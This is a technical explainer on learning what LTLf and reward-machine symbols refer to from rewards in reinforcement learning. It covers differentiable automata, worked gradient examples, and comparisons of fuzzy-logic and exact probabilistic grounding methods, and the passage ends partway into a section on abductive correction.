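# Learning what task symbols refer to while learning the policy in reinforcement learning

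## Temporal tasks, reward machines and the missing labeling function

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to behave by acting in an environment and collecting numerical rewards. Many tasks people want the agent to do concern the order of events, such as fetching the coffee and then bringing it to the office, or reaching the exit without ever crossing a forbidden zone. Researchers often write these tasks as temporal logic formulas or as small automata called reward machines. Both use symbols such as "coffee" or "door", which are only names until something connects them to the agent's sensor data. In most of the literature, an engineer supplies that connection in advance.

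A line of work that began in 2024 removes the labeling function. The agent receives the task in symbols but sees raw images, so it has to learn from its rewards which images count as "door" while it is still learning how to get there. An agent can score well this way even if its symbols don't mean what the task's author intended. The main open question about these methods is whether the symbols do take on their intended meanings.

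### The running example

A common test world is a small grid that imitates the video game Minecraft. *DeepDFA* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2026) describes a version with a pickaxe, a gem, a door and a lava cell, where all other cells are empty. A robot has to visit the pickaxe and the gem in either order and then reach the door, without ever touching the lava. At each step the agent gets a picture of the grid with the robot in it, made of 64 by 64 pixels with three color channels, or 12,288 numbers.

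Reinforcement learning usually models a world like this as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for a policy that maximizes the expected return, which is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … over an episode. The Markov assumption is that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the next state and the next reward.

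The picture does not satisfy that assumption. Suppose the robot starts in the middle of a corridor, with the pickaxe at the left end and the gem at the right end. It goes left, touches the pickaxe and returns to its starting cell. The picture is now identical to the one at the start, but going left is no longer a good move. The picture does not determine the reward either, because stepping on the door completes the task only if the robot has already visited both items, and the picture does not show which items it has visited. Such a reward is non-Markovian, which means it is a function of the whole history of states and actions, r: (S × A)* → ℝ, where the star means "sequences of any length".

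One remedy is to feed the history into a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from step to step and has to learn what to remember. But the task designer already knows that in this task the robot only needs to remember which of the two items it has visited, whether it has since reached the door, and whether it has touched lava.

### From a formula to a machine

Linear temporal logic on finite traces, LTLf for short, is a language for rules about the order of events in a finite sequence. A trace is the sequence of symbols that an episode produces. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, give the formal semantics. Besides the usual "and" (∧) and "not" (¬), three operators matter for what follows:

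- F φ, "eventually": φ holds now or at some later step of the trace.
- G φ, "globally": φ holds now and at every later step up to the end.
- φ U ψ, "until": ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step from now until just before that one.

"Until" (U) is the basic operator. F φ abbreviates "true U φ", and G φ abbreviates ¬F ¬φ. Some formulas change meaning when traces are finite. G F φ requires φ to recur forever on an infinite trace, but on a finite one, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, it only requires φ to hold at the last step.

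The running example then becomes

F(pickaxe ∧ F door) ∧ F(gem ∧ F door) ∧ G ¬lava

The robot must at some point be at the pickaxe and later at the door, at some point be at the gem and later at the door, and never be on lava. The English sentence leaves open what happens if the robot steps on the door too early, but the formula must settle this. This formula allows an early visit as long as the robot comes back. Adding (¬door U pickaxe) ∧ (¬door U gem) would forbid early visits.

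An algorithm can translate any LTLf formula into a deterministic finite automaton (DFA). A DFA has a finite alphabet Σ of input symbols, a finite set Q of states, a start state q₀, a transition function δ: Q × Σ → Q, and a set of accepting states. It reads a trace one symbol at a time and ends in an accepting state exactly when the trace satisfies the formula. In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the formula's size, though Umili and colleagues note that the automaton is often quite small in practice.

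A Moore machine has an output function λ: Q → O in place of the accepting states, so it produces an output at every step instead of only accepting or rejecting at the end. Here, a reward machine is a Moore machine whose outputs are rewards. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), the standard account, uses a more general definition in which each machine state can output a reward function over environment transitions. One reward per machine state is enough for the grid world.

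The machine for the formula above has six states. Each table cell gives the next state when the machine reads the symbol at the head of that column.

| Machine state | pickaxe | gem | door | lava | empty | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0: nothing visited | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1: pickaxe visited | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2: gem visited | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 3: both visited | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
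| 4: task complete | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 5: lava touched | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | −1 |

The trace "empty, gem, empty, pickaxe, door" takes the machine from state 0 through states 0, 2, 2 and 3 to state 4. State 4 still has a transition to state 5 because G ¬lava applies to the whole trace, but that transition is never taken if the episode ends at success. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues, 2026) ends episodes this way and uses the same three reward values as the last column. This reward is sparse, meaning that it changes only at success or failure. A dense reward would also rise with each step of progress, such as the move from state 0 to state 1.

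The machine state records information about the past that the picture doesn't show. In the corridor, an agent that sees the starting picture should find either item if the machine state is 0 and go right if it is 1. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that the pairs (s, q) of environment state and machine state form an ordinary MDP, in which any policy earns the same expected discounted return as in the original task. Standard learning algorithms therefore apply without modification.

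### The labeling function

The columns of the transition table are labeled with symbols, but the environment produces images. The labeling function L: S → Σ is the true mapping from each observation to the symbol that holds in it. Applying it to every observation in an episode gives the trace L(s₁), L(s₂), …, L(s_T). The machine reads this trace, and the output of the state it reaches is the reward.

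Toro Icarte and colleagues require a labeling function, L, as part of the problem. They describe the symbols as standing for high-level events "that the agent can detect". This requirement is easy to meet in their office grid world, where an event such as picking up coffee occurs when the agent stands on a marked cell. For an agent that sees only images, L is an image classifier that someone has to build.

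Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, object that the user has to create a suitable labeling function for each environment and task. Their machines don't need labels because the conditions on the transitions are formulas over the observation itself. That seems attractive when an observation consists of a few meaningful quantities, such as position and speed, but it is harder to imagine a readable formula for "door" over 12,288 pixel values.

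Umili and colleagues motivate their approach by observing that rules about order can carry over from one domain to another, while perception is specific to each. The rule "pickaxe and gem before door" makes sense in any grid, whatever the door looks like. So it is reasonable to write the rule by hand and have the system learn the perception.

### Known, noisy and unknown labels

Methods differ in how much of the labeling function they take for granted.

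With known labels, the agent can query L and always gets the right answer. Most of the reward-machine literature works in this setting, including most methods that learn the machine itself from experience, as Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) observe in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*. They add that errors in detecting events lead such methods to learn incorrect machines.

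When labels are noisy, the agent's detector is sometimes wrong, and even a good detector can leave a lot of doubt. Parac and colleagues give the example of an office grid with 108 cells, two of which have a coffee machine. The coffee sensor fires 99% of the time on a cell with coffee and 1% of the time on a cell without it. When the sensor fires, the probability that the cell has coffee is only about 65%, because 106 cells have no coffee and only two do.

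*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways an agent can misuse such a detector. In one example, a mining robot has to dig up gold and carry it to a depot, and its detector assigns a 60% probability of gold to a cell that holds worthless pyrite. If the robot rounds this up to "gold", its machine state is wrong from then on. Keeping a probability for every machine state avoids the rounding, but the detector's errors on repeated queries are correlated, so these probabilities can become very inaccurate if the agent treats each answer as fresh evidence. Even so, the robot starts with a usable idea of where gold is likely to be.

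With unknown labels there is no detector at all, good or bad. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024), in *Neural Reward Machines*, took up this case for an agent learning a single task, and it is the only one of the three that concerns the methods described from here on. The agent has

- the task, as an LTLf formula or as the equivalent reward machine, which means the complete table above, with its column names and its rewards;
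- the observations s₁, …, s_T of every episode it plays;
- the rewards r₁, …, r_T that came with them.

The agent has neither the labeling function L nor any labeled images, and it does not see the true machine state. It has to learn both a policy and a grounder, a trainable classifier that approximates L and outputs a probability for each symbol. Before training, the grounder's weights are random, so the machine state that the agent computes from the grounder's outputs is unreliable, but the policy still has to act on that estimate.

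The table lets the agent infer some labels from rewards. A reward of −1 occurs only in state 5, and only lava leads there, so the picture that comes with the first −1 of an episode must show lava. Umili and colleagues likewise note that, in their experiments, symbols the agent must avoid are easier to ground because they produce a negative reward at once. The picture that comes with the first reward of 1 must show the door, and the pickaxe and the gem must have appeared earlier, though the reward doesn't reveal at which steps. Learning from such clues by gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, requires a differentiable version of the automaton. Even then, the rewards may not determine every label, since swapping "pickaxe" and "gem" throughout the table leaves every reward unchanged.

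*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) addresses a related, even harder problem in which both the reward machine and the labeling function are unknown.

### One symbol at a time

The table has one column per symbol, so it assumes that exactly one symbol holds at each time step. This assumption comes from business process modeling, where the Declare framework allows exactly one task to run at a time. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali call it the Declare assumption in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces* and write it as an LTLf formula that requires some symbol to hold at every step and no two different symbols to hold together. The grid world satisfies the assumption because the robot always stands on exactly one cell, and the symbol "empty" holds on cells without an item.

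Assuming that exactly one symbol is true at each step simplifies both halves of the problem. Grounding becomes ordinary classification with one class per symbol, as Pannacci and colleagues point out. The automaton for a formula reduces to one that reads single symbols, and *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) also uses this simplification.

In many real scenes, more than one proposition is true at once. At a road crossing, the light can be red while a pedestrian is on the road, and a self-driving car needs to know both. Without the assumption that only one proposition is true at a time, the machine has to read sets of symbols, and n propositions have 2ⁿ subsets. Ten propositions give 1,024 subsets, and twenty give more than a million. Pannacci and colleagues say that adopting the assumption loses no generality, since one can always treat each subset as a symbol of a larger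 alphabet. This is true of what the formalism can express, but the grounder then has to distinguish exponentially many classes, some of which the agent may rarely or never encounter.

In practice the number can be much smaller, if someone knows which combinations are possible. Umili and colleagues tested their method on surveillance videos of two people, with nine propositions: whether each person is inactive, active, walking or running, and whether the two are close together. Nine propositions have 512 subsets, but each person is in exactly one of the four conditions at a time, so only 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations are possible. The grounder needed only four classes rather than 32, because a network sorted each person into one of the four conditions and the system multiplied the probabilities to score each combination. The system did not learn the ninth proposition, closeness, but used a fixed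 threshold on the distance between the two people.

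## Making the automaton differentiable so that rewards can train a classifier

The grounder's network gives each symbol a score z_j, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k). The grounder has to learn by weak supervision, meaning from labels on whole sequences or from rewards, without labels on individual observations.

Gradient descent updates a network's weights according to how a small change in them would change the error. This doesn't work if the grounder passes only its most probable symbol to an ordinary automaton. For example, if "door" has probability 0.50, raising "gem" from 0.30 to 0.31 doesn't change the automaton's output, so the derivative is zero. Once "gem" overtakes "door", the output jumps. *Neural Reward Machines* and *DeepDFA* both avoid this problem by passing all the symbol probabilities through the automaton and keeping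 a probability for each of its states.

### The machine as matrices

A smaller task than the grid world, "gem, then door", or F(gem ∧ F door), shows how this works. Its symbols are gem, door and empty. The machine has three states: 0 (nothing yet), 1 (gem visited) and 2 (done). Only state 2 gives a reward.

In *Neural Reward Machines*, Umili and colleagues write such a machine as

- an initial state vector q(0), with a 1 for the start state and 0 elsewhere, here (1, 0, 0);
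- one transition matrix T_j for each symbol j, with a row for each current state and a 1 in the column of the next state;
- a reward matrix R, with a row for each state and a column for each distinct reward value.

The table below lists the matrices row by row. The two columns of R stand for "no reward" and "reward".

| Current state | T_gem | T_door | T_empty | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
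| 0: nothing yet | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1: gem visited | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2: done | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1) |

R treats reward values as categories, so predicting the reward becomes a classification problem. The grid world's six-state machine would need five 6 × 6 transition matrices and, because its rewards are 0, 1 and −1, a 6 × 3 reward matrix.

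If the symbols are certain, multiplying by these matrices is the same as looking up the next state. The vector (1, 0, 0) times T_gem is (0, 1, 0), and that times T_door is (0, 0, 1), the final state. When the grounder supplies probabilities instead, the machine takes every transition at once and weights each by the probability of its symbol:

q(t) = Σ_j p_j(t) [q(t−1) T_j]

r(t) = q(t) R

Here p_j(t) is the grounder's probability for symbol j in observation s_t. The vector q(t) is the machine-state belief, a probability distribution over the machine's states, and r(t) gives a probability for each possible reward. Both lines contain only multiplication and addition, so r(t) has a derivative with respect to every output of the grounder.

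The recursion is exact. *NeSyA* (Manginas, Paliouras and De Raedt, 2024) uses the same recursion for automata with logical formulas on their transitions, and proves that each entry of the belief equals the summed probability of all traces that lead the machine to that state. Listing the traces would be impractical, because five symbols and 30 steps allow about 10²¹ of them, but the recursion needs only a few thousand multiplications for the grid-world machine. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) attributes this reduction to the distributive law, which allows traces that share part of their path to share the arithmetic for it.

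### The loss, and which part learns

The training loss compares the predicted rewards with the ones the agent received. It is the cross-entropy

L = −Σ_t ln r(t)[r_t]

where r(t)[r_t] is the probability that the model gave to the reward observed at step t. The loss is zero if the model was certain of every reward and right each time, and it grows without limit as the probability of an observed reward goes to zero.

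*DeepDFA* has two versions of this loss. To classify finished image sequences, Umili and colleagues compare only the last output with the sequence's label. In reinforcement learning, they sum the loss over all steps, which is possible because the environment returns a reward at every step. Even a reward of 0 counts as a label, because it is evidence that the machine had not yet reached a rewarded state.

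The designer sets q(0), the transition matrices and R from the known task, and they stay fixed during training. The gradient passes through them to the grounder, whose weights are the only ones updated. If the matrices were trainable, gradient descent could reduce the loss by changing the task's rule instead of improving the grounder.

An early experiment in *Visual Reward Machines*, a 2023 workshop paper by Umili, Argenziano and colleagues, tested the mechanism without learning a policy. They simulated 40 episodes of the pickaxe-and-gem task, half of them successful, with 30 images each. They fixed the machine to the task and trained only the image classifier on the reward labels, using rewards that rose as the agent came closer to finishing. The model learned to predict the rewards well. A standard recurrent network trained on the same data reached only 40% sequence accuracy and almost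 never predicted the two rarest reward values. The model's accuracy on single images stayed below 100% because the task treats the gem and the pickaxe alike.

### The softmax temperature

The published equations contain one more ingredient, which can confuse a reader who has only the known-machine case in mind. They do not use the matrices directly. Each row of T or R is the softmax of a row of parameters θ divided by a temperature τ:

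T = softmax(θ_T / τ), with 0 < τ ≤ 1

At τ = 1 this is the ordinary softmax, and as τ approaches 0, each row approaches a single 1 among zeros, as in a deterministic automaton.

The temperature τ is used when the automaton itself is learned from data. Gradient descent can't make small changes to a deterministic transition table, so training starts with soft transitions and hardens them. In their 2024 work on learning automata, Umili and colleagues start at τ = 1 and multiply τ by a constant below 1 after every epoch (one pass through the data). They warn that starting at a low temperature can prevent the system from learning properly, and that rounding a soft automaton only at the end can produce one that performs differently from the trained model.

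None of this is necessary with a known machine, because the matrices already contain only zeros and ones. *Neural Reward Machines* allows the temperature to be left out. *DeepDFA* keeps the softmax for uniform notation and sets the parameters θ to the zeros and ones of the known matrices. Umili and colleagues write that this does not affect the predictions, but that is true only at low temperatures. At τ = 1, the softmax turns the row (1, 0, 0) into about (0.58, 0.21, 0.21). In the small task, if a perfect grounder identifies "gem" and then "door" with certainty, the resulting belief in the final state would be only 0.50, even before softening R. At τ = 0.1, the same row keeps more than 99.9% of its weight on the correct state. It is safer to drop the softmax on the matrices of a known machine, as the calculations below do.

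### A worked example

An agent plays a two-step episode of "gem, then door". The half-trained grounder returns these probabilities:

| | gem | door | empty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Step 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The machine starts in state 0. At step 1 only "gem" moves it, so q(1) = (0.5, 0.5, 0). At step 2 the three entries are

- state 0: 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.4, since the machine stays in state 0 on "door" and "empty";
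- state 1: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.3, by arriving on "gem" or by staying on "gem" or "empty";
- state 2: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, by going from state 1 on "door".

So q(2) = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), and the predicted chance of reward is 0.3. Step 1 adds nothing to the loss because no trace can finish the task in one step and the agent got no reward there.

Suppose a reward arrives at step 2. The loss is −ln 0.3 = 1.20. Only one two-step trace earns a reward, so the predicted chance of reward is the product p_gem(1) × p_door(2), and the loss splits into −ln p_gem(1) − ln p_door(2). Its derivative is −1/0.5 = −2 with respect to the first "gem" probability and −1/0.6 = −1.67 with respect to the second "door" probability. Both are negative, so gradient descent raises both probabilities, with a stronger effect on "gem", which had the lower one. This single reward gives the classifier the same loss it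 would have if someone had labeled the first image "gem" and the second "door".

If no reward arrives, the loss is −ln(1 − 0.5 × 0.6) = −ln 0.7 = 0.36. The derivatives are 0.6/0.7 = +0.86 for the first image's "gem" probability and 0.5/0.7 = +0.71 for the second image's "door" probability, so training lowers both. These derivatives are less than half as large as when a reward arrives. The signal is also much less specific, because eight of the nine possible traces earn nothing. The first image may not have been a gem, or the second may not have been a door, and the lack of reward doesn't indicate what either image showed instead.

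The two cases have a common interpretation. Given the reward, Bayes' rule turns the grounder's probability for each symbol into an updated one. Working the derivative back through the grounder's softmax gives a short formula for the gradient on each score when the loss covers one final reward:

∂L/∂z_j(t) = p_j(t) − p̂_j(t)

where p̂_j(t) is the updated probability. An ordinary classifier has the same gradient, with the true label in place of p̂. So the machine in effect converts rewards into soft labels for the images.

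| | Before | After a reward | After no reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of "gem" at step 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Probability of "door" at step 2 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.43 |

A gradient step of size 1 on the scores would raise the predicted chance of reward from 0.30 to 0.50 in the first case and lower it to 0.23 in the second. A real update changes the network's weights, so it also shifts the outputs for every similar image.

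Umili and colleagues write that, with a reward only at completion, unsuccessful episodes would give the grounder no feedback. This slightly overstates the problem. Under their own loss function, as the second case shows, these episodes give weak feedback that is hard to attribute to any one image.

A weakness of the soft labels is that they come partly from the grounder's own outputs. When several traces explain a reward, the update favors those to which the grounder already assigned high probability. Training can therefore reinforce a preference that came only from the random starting weights, which affects what the symbols end up meaning.

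### How credit travels back through time

For longer episodes, a second recursion that runs backward shows where the gradient goes. Let b(t) be a column vector whose entry for state q is the probability of the observed final reward, given that the machine is in state q after step t. At the last step T, b(T) is the column of R for that reward. Before that,

b(t−1) = Σ_j p_j(t) T_j b(t)

and the derivative of the predicted probability with respect to p_j(t) is q(t−1) T_j b(t). The forward belief summarizes how the machine could have come to this step, and the backward vector summarizes what could follow.

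In the rewarded episode above, b(2) = (0, 0, 1) and b(1) = (0, 0.6, 1). "Gem" at step 1 leads to state 1, whose entry in b(1) is 0.6. "Door" and "empty" leave the machine in state 0, whose entry is 0. Dividing these entries by the predicted probability and changing the sign gives −2 for "gem" and 0 for the other two, as before.

*From Derivatives to Exact Sequence Substitution Effects in Dynamic Programming* (2026) explains that in hidden Markov models, which use a similar forward sum, the backward quantities are the derivatives of the total with respect to the forward ones. Software that differentiates the forward recursion therefore carries out this second recursion automatically, so nobody has to program it.

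The gradient for a symbol depends on differences between the entries of b(t). If every state leads to the observed reward with nearly the same probability, it hardly matters which symbol occurred, and the gradients on all the symbols of that step are nearly equal. The softmax cancels the part that these gradients share. Long episodes tend to make the probabilities nearly equal while the grounder is still poor.

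In this example, the grounder gives every symbol a probability of 1/3 on every image, and the only label is that the machine ended in its final state. The next table shows how much a success changes the probability of "gem" at step 1.

| Steps in the episode | Predicted chance of success | "Gem" at step 1 before | "Gem" at step 1 after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.3333 | 1.0000 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.3333 | 0.3624 |
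| 30 | 0.9999 | 0.3333 | 0.3334 |

A random grounder detects a gem followed by a door in almost any 30-step episode. It therefore already predicts success, so a successful episode provides almost no training signal.

Failures partly make up for this. The same grounder gives a failed 30-step episode a probability of less than 0.0001, a loss of about 9.4, and the updated probability of "empty" rises from 0.33 to 0.48 at every step. The grounder therefore first learns that most images show nothing of interest, which happens to be right in a grid of mostly empty cells. Successes then become more informative. If the grounder has come to give "gem" and "door" 0.05 each, a success after 30 steps raises the probability of "gem" at step 1 from 0.05 to 0.087. This signal is weak because the gem could also have appeared at many other steps.

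So long sequences hurt training mainly when the grounder is unsure of the symbols. A plain recurrent network can lose its gradient by repeatedly multiplying by small weights, which is known as the vanishing gradient problem. Here the rows of each step's combined transition matrix always sum to 1, so total probability is conserved. If the grounder is nearly certain of the symbols between two distant steps, credit can pass between them almost intact. In experiments on synthetic image sequences with one label per sequence, Manginas and colleagues report average test accuracies between 98% and 100% at length 10 and between 94% and 100% at length 30, across three temporal patterns. Thirty steps are evidently manageable, at least with a fixed dataset that contains both failures and successes from the start, but learning is harder for an agent that has to find its own successes.

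Intermediate rewards reduce the number of steps over which credit must be passed back. Suppose the small machine gave a distinct reward on entering state 1. The loss would then contain the term −ln 0.5 for step 1, and "gem" would get a gradient of −2 from it, however long the rest of the episode lasted. Umili and colleagues use a dense reward for this reason and set it by the distance from each machine state to the nearest final state. In their example, a task of visiting three items in any order, a reward at completion shows only that the last image was one of the three items. The dense reward is far more informative because it sorts the machine's eight states into four reward levels, although the loss still doesn't distinguish between states at the same distance.

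### Independence between steps

The forward recursion multiplies the previous belief by the current symbol probabilities, which treats the grounder's errors at different steps as independent. Manginas and colleagues make this assumption explicit by stating that the probability of a trace is the product of the probabilities at its steps. Parac and colleagues describe a different independence assumption as common in work on noisy labels. It concerns several propositions at the same step, each with its own detector, so a softmax over mutually exclusive symbols does not need it.

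Symbols at different steps are often not independent. Suppose the robot bumps into a wall and stays in the same cell, so it sees the same picture twice, and the classifier assigns probability 0.5 to "gem" and 0.3 to "door" both times. The recursion gives "gem, then door" a probability of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, but the true probability is zero because the cell cannot be a gem at one step and a door at the next.

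Repetition can inflate the belief much further. Suppose the mining robot of Li and colleagues keeps digging in a cell that has a 30% chance of gold according to its detector. The recursion, which they call Independent Belief Updating, puts the chance that the robot has found gold at 51% after two digs and at 1 − 0.7^k after k digs. The correct value stays at 30%, because the cell either has gold or doesn't. Agents trained on this belief learned to dig in the same cell repeatedly. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022), an earlier version of that work, describes a cleaning robot outside a kitchen where each chore has a one-in-three chance of already being done. If the robot waits ten steps without looking inside, the recursion puts the chance that the dishes are clean at 98%.

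Li and colleagues describe an earlier visual method by Umili and co-workers as similar to Independent Belief Updating, so the criticism applies to the methods here as well. The size of the error depends on the environment. In the grid world, each picture fully determines its symbol, so a correct grounder outputs zeros and ones, and the belief is exact because there is no uncertainty to compound. The error then occurs only during training, and the network reduces it by giving identical pictures identical outputs, so that the gradients from repeated views add up on the same weights. In the kitchen, the observation doesn't fully determine the symbol, and even an ideal grounder would produce the wrong machine-state belief.

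## Other ways to learn symbols from a temporal formula, and how they compare

The matrix layer is one of several ways to train a grounder from a temporal formula. Most of the others come from research on a simpler problem than reinforcement learning. In that problem, each training image sequence is labeled by whether it satisfies a known LTLf formula, but the individual images are unlabeled. The sequence label serves the same purpose as a reward at the end of an episode. The methods differ in how they use the formula and how they calculate with uncertain symbols.

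### Fuzzy truth values on an automaton

Umili, Capobianco and De Giacomo proposed a fuzzy automaton in *Grounding LTLf Specifications in Image Sequences* (2023), to their knowledge the first method that learned symbols from a temporal specification in this way. Later papers call it FuzzyDFA or FuzzyA. Fuzzy logic gives every statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and replaces the logical connectives with arithmetic. FuzzyDFA uses the product version:

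- "a and b" becomes ab;
- "a or b" becomes a + b − ab;
- "not a" becomes 1 − a.

An algorithm first translates the formula into a DFA. The grounder outputs a truth value for each symbol in each image, and the system uses these to compute a truth value for the automaton being in each state. The automaton is in state q after an image if, for at least one transition into q, it was in that transition's starting state and the image satisfies the transition's condition. Replacing the logical connectives in this rule with arithmetic makes it differentiable. The loss is 1 minus the truth value of the correct output, and its gradient passes through the fixed automaton to the grounder.

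These truth values don't behave like probabilities. In the two-step episode of "gem, then door" above, the exact machine-state belief was (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). FuzzyDFA's rule gives (0.4, 0.28, 0.3), which sums to 0.98 instead of 1. The automaton can be in state 1 in two ways, with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2. These are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities should be added, but the fuzzy "or" also subtracts their product, as if they were independent.

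The error grows with the length of the sequence. With the earlier grounder that gives every symbol a probability of 1/3, the fuzzy automaton gives a success probability of 0.55 after 10 steps and 0.59 after 30, when the correct values are 0.90 and 0.9999. Lorello, Manginas and colleagues (2025) say in *LTLZinc* that product fuzzy logic overestimates probabilities. This is true when the alternatives overlap. For example, joining a half-true statement to itself with "or" gives 0.75 instead of 0.5. But in a deterministic automaton the ways into a state are mutually exclusive, so fuzzy logic underestimates the probabilities. In both cases the error disappears once the grounder is certain, because fuzzy logic agrees with ordinary logic on zeros and ones.

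### Logical conditions on the transitions

NeSyA, the system of Manginas and colleagues, uses the same exact recursion as the matrix layer but with a symbolic automaton. Each transition in a symbolic automaton has a guard, a logical formula over propositions, several of which can be true at once. In their example, if the driver is tired or the road is blocked, the car must not be going fast at the next step. One of the guards is ¬fast ∧ (tired ∨ blocked).

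The grounder gives each proposition its own probability. Suppose these are 0.8 for "tired", 0.3 for "blocked" and 0.6 for "fast". Three combinations of truth values satisfy the guard, and NeSyA adds up their probabilities:

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.344

This operation is called weighted model counting. The number of combinations can double with every added proposition, so NeSyA first compiles each guard into a circuit of additions and multiplications. Compiling may take a lot of computation, but it happens only once. Each evaluation then takes time proportional to the size of the circuit, and gradients pass back through the circuit to the grounder. For any combination of truth values, exactly one of the guards on a state's outgoing transitions holds, so the probabilities of those transitions always sum to 1.

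NeSyA therefore doesn't need the one-symbol assumption or a separate column for every combination of propositions. But its formula multiplies the propositions' probabilities, which treats them as independent within a step and so poorly suits symbols that exclude each other. With "gem" at 0.5 and "door" at 0.3, it would assign 0.15 to the impossible case that the robot stands on both. A designer could write the exclusions into the guards, but Umili and colleagues point out that this complicates the automaton needlessly, and they prefer one symbol per transition wherever the one-symbol assumption holds.

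General-purpose languages that combine logic programs with neural networks can solve the same problem, but much more slowly. Manginas and colleagues found that one training update on sequences of 30 images took 0.08 seconds with NeSyA and about 30 seconds with DeepStochLog, which computes the same result.

### Evaluating the formula without an automaton

FuzzyDFA and NeSyA both need an automaton whose size can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula. *T-ILR* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2025) avoids building this automaton by evaluating the formula itself in fuzzy logic. *Time to Reason* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea further in a system called ∂LTLf.

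∂LTLf treats the formula as a tree. The leaves are the symbols, with the grounder's truth value for each image, and the system works upwards to the root. Every operator turns the values below it into a new value for each time step. "Until", for instance, follows a rule that starts at the end of the sequence and moves backward:

value of (φ U ψ) at step t = ψ at t, or (φ at t and the value of (φ U ψ) at t + 1)

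The value of the whole formula at the first step is the predicted label. A cross-entropy loss compares it with the true label, and the gradient passes back through the tree to the grounder.

The result depends on the arithmetic used for "and" and "or". The next table shows the results for the two-step episode under three fuzzy logics, with the same grounder outputs as before. It also includes a second way of writing the task, which uses the operator X ("next"). X means that there is a next step and the formula holds there.

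| Logic | a and b | a or b | F(gem ∧ F door) | F(gem ∧ X F door) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product | ab | a + b − ab | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Exact probability | | | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If a cell can't be both gem and door, the two formulas describe the same task. Product logic still gives F(gem ∧ F door) a higher value, 0.44 against 0.30, because that formula also counts the case where a single image shows both. An automaton that reads one symbol per step excludes this case by construction, whereas here the designer has to write the formula to exclude it.

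Some formulas that are equivalent in ordinary LTLf without any such assumption can still have different values in fuzzy logic. "Weak until", written a W b, requires a to hold until b does, or to the end if b never does. In ordinary logic, one can define it as (a U b) ∨ G a. Andreoni and colleagues compare this definition with a direct recursive rule for W on a two-step trace where a has the values 0.5 and 0.4 and b has 0.6 and 0.7. In product logic, the recursive rule gives 0.764 and the definition gives 0.792. In Łukasiewicz logic, they give 1 and 0.8. Of the three logics, only Gödel logic always gives both the same value, because min and max obey the distributive law that the proof of equivalence needs. The usual definitions of two related operators, "release" in terms of W and "strong release" in terms of U, fail in the other two logics for the same reason. A designer who replaces a formula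 with a textbook equivalent may therefore change the training signal unintentionally.

Gödel logic has the best algebraic properties of the three but trains poorly, because min and max each pass the gradient to only one of their inputs. In the table's first formula, the value 0.50 comes from the truth of "gem" at step 1. Training at first changes only that number, and "door" at step 2 gets no gradient until "gem" rises above 0.6. In Łukasiewicz logic, when "globally" joins n steps with "and", the gradient is nonzero only if the average truth value is above (n − 1)/n. Only a fraction 1/n! of all possible inputs meets this condition, which is less than one in three million for ten steps. The product passes some gradient to nearly every input.

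T-ILR uses Gödel logic and adds a refinement layer. The layer takes the grounder's outputs and the sequence label, which starts at 0, and looks for the smallest change to these numbers that would make the specification fully true. Finding this change is intractable in general, but each single connective has a closed-form solution. The layer applies these solutions from the root of the formula down to the leaves and repeats the pass if necessary. In the later comparison by Andreoni and colleagues, T-ILR's average accuracies match those of ∂LTLf with Gödel logic to the last printed digit in every setting. The refinement apparently slowed training without improving accuracy.

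### Correcting the grounder's labels by abduction

Abductive methods reason from an outcome back to an explanation, using crisp logic with no truth values between 0 and 1. As Umili and colleagues describe these methods in the FuzzyDFA paper, the grounder first predicts symbols for the images. If these contradict the known label, a reasoning module corrects them to fit the formula and the label better. The grounder then trains on the corrected symbols as if a person had supplied them, and correction and training alternate.

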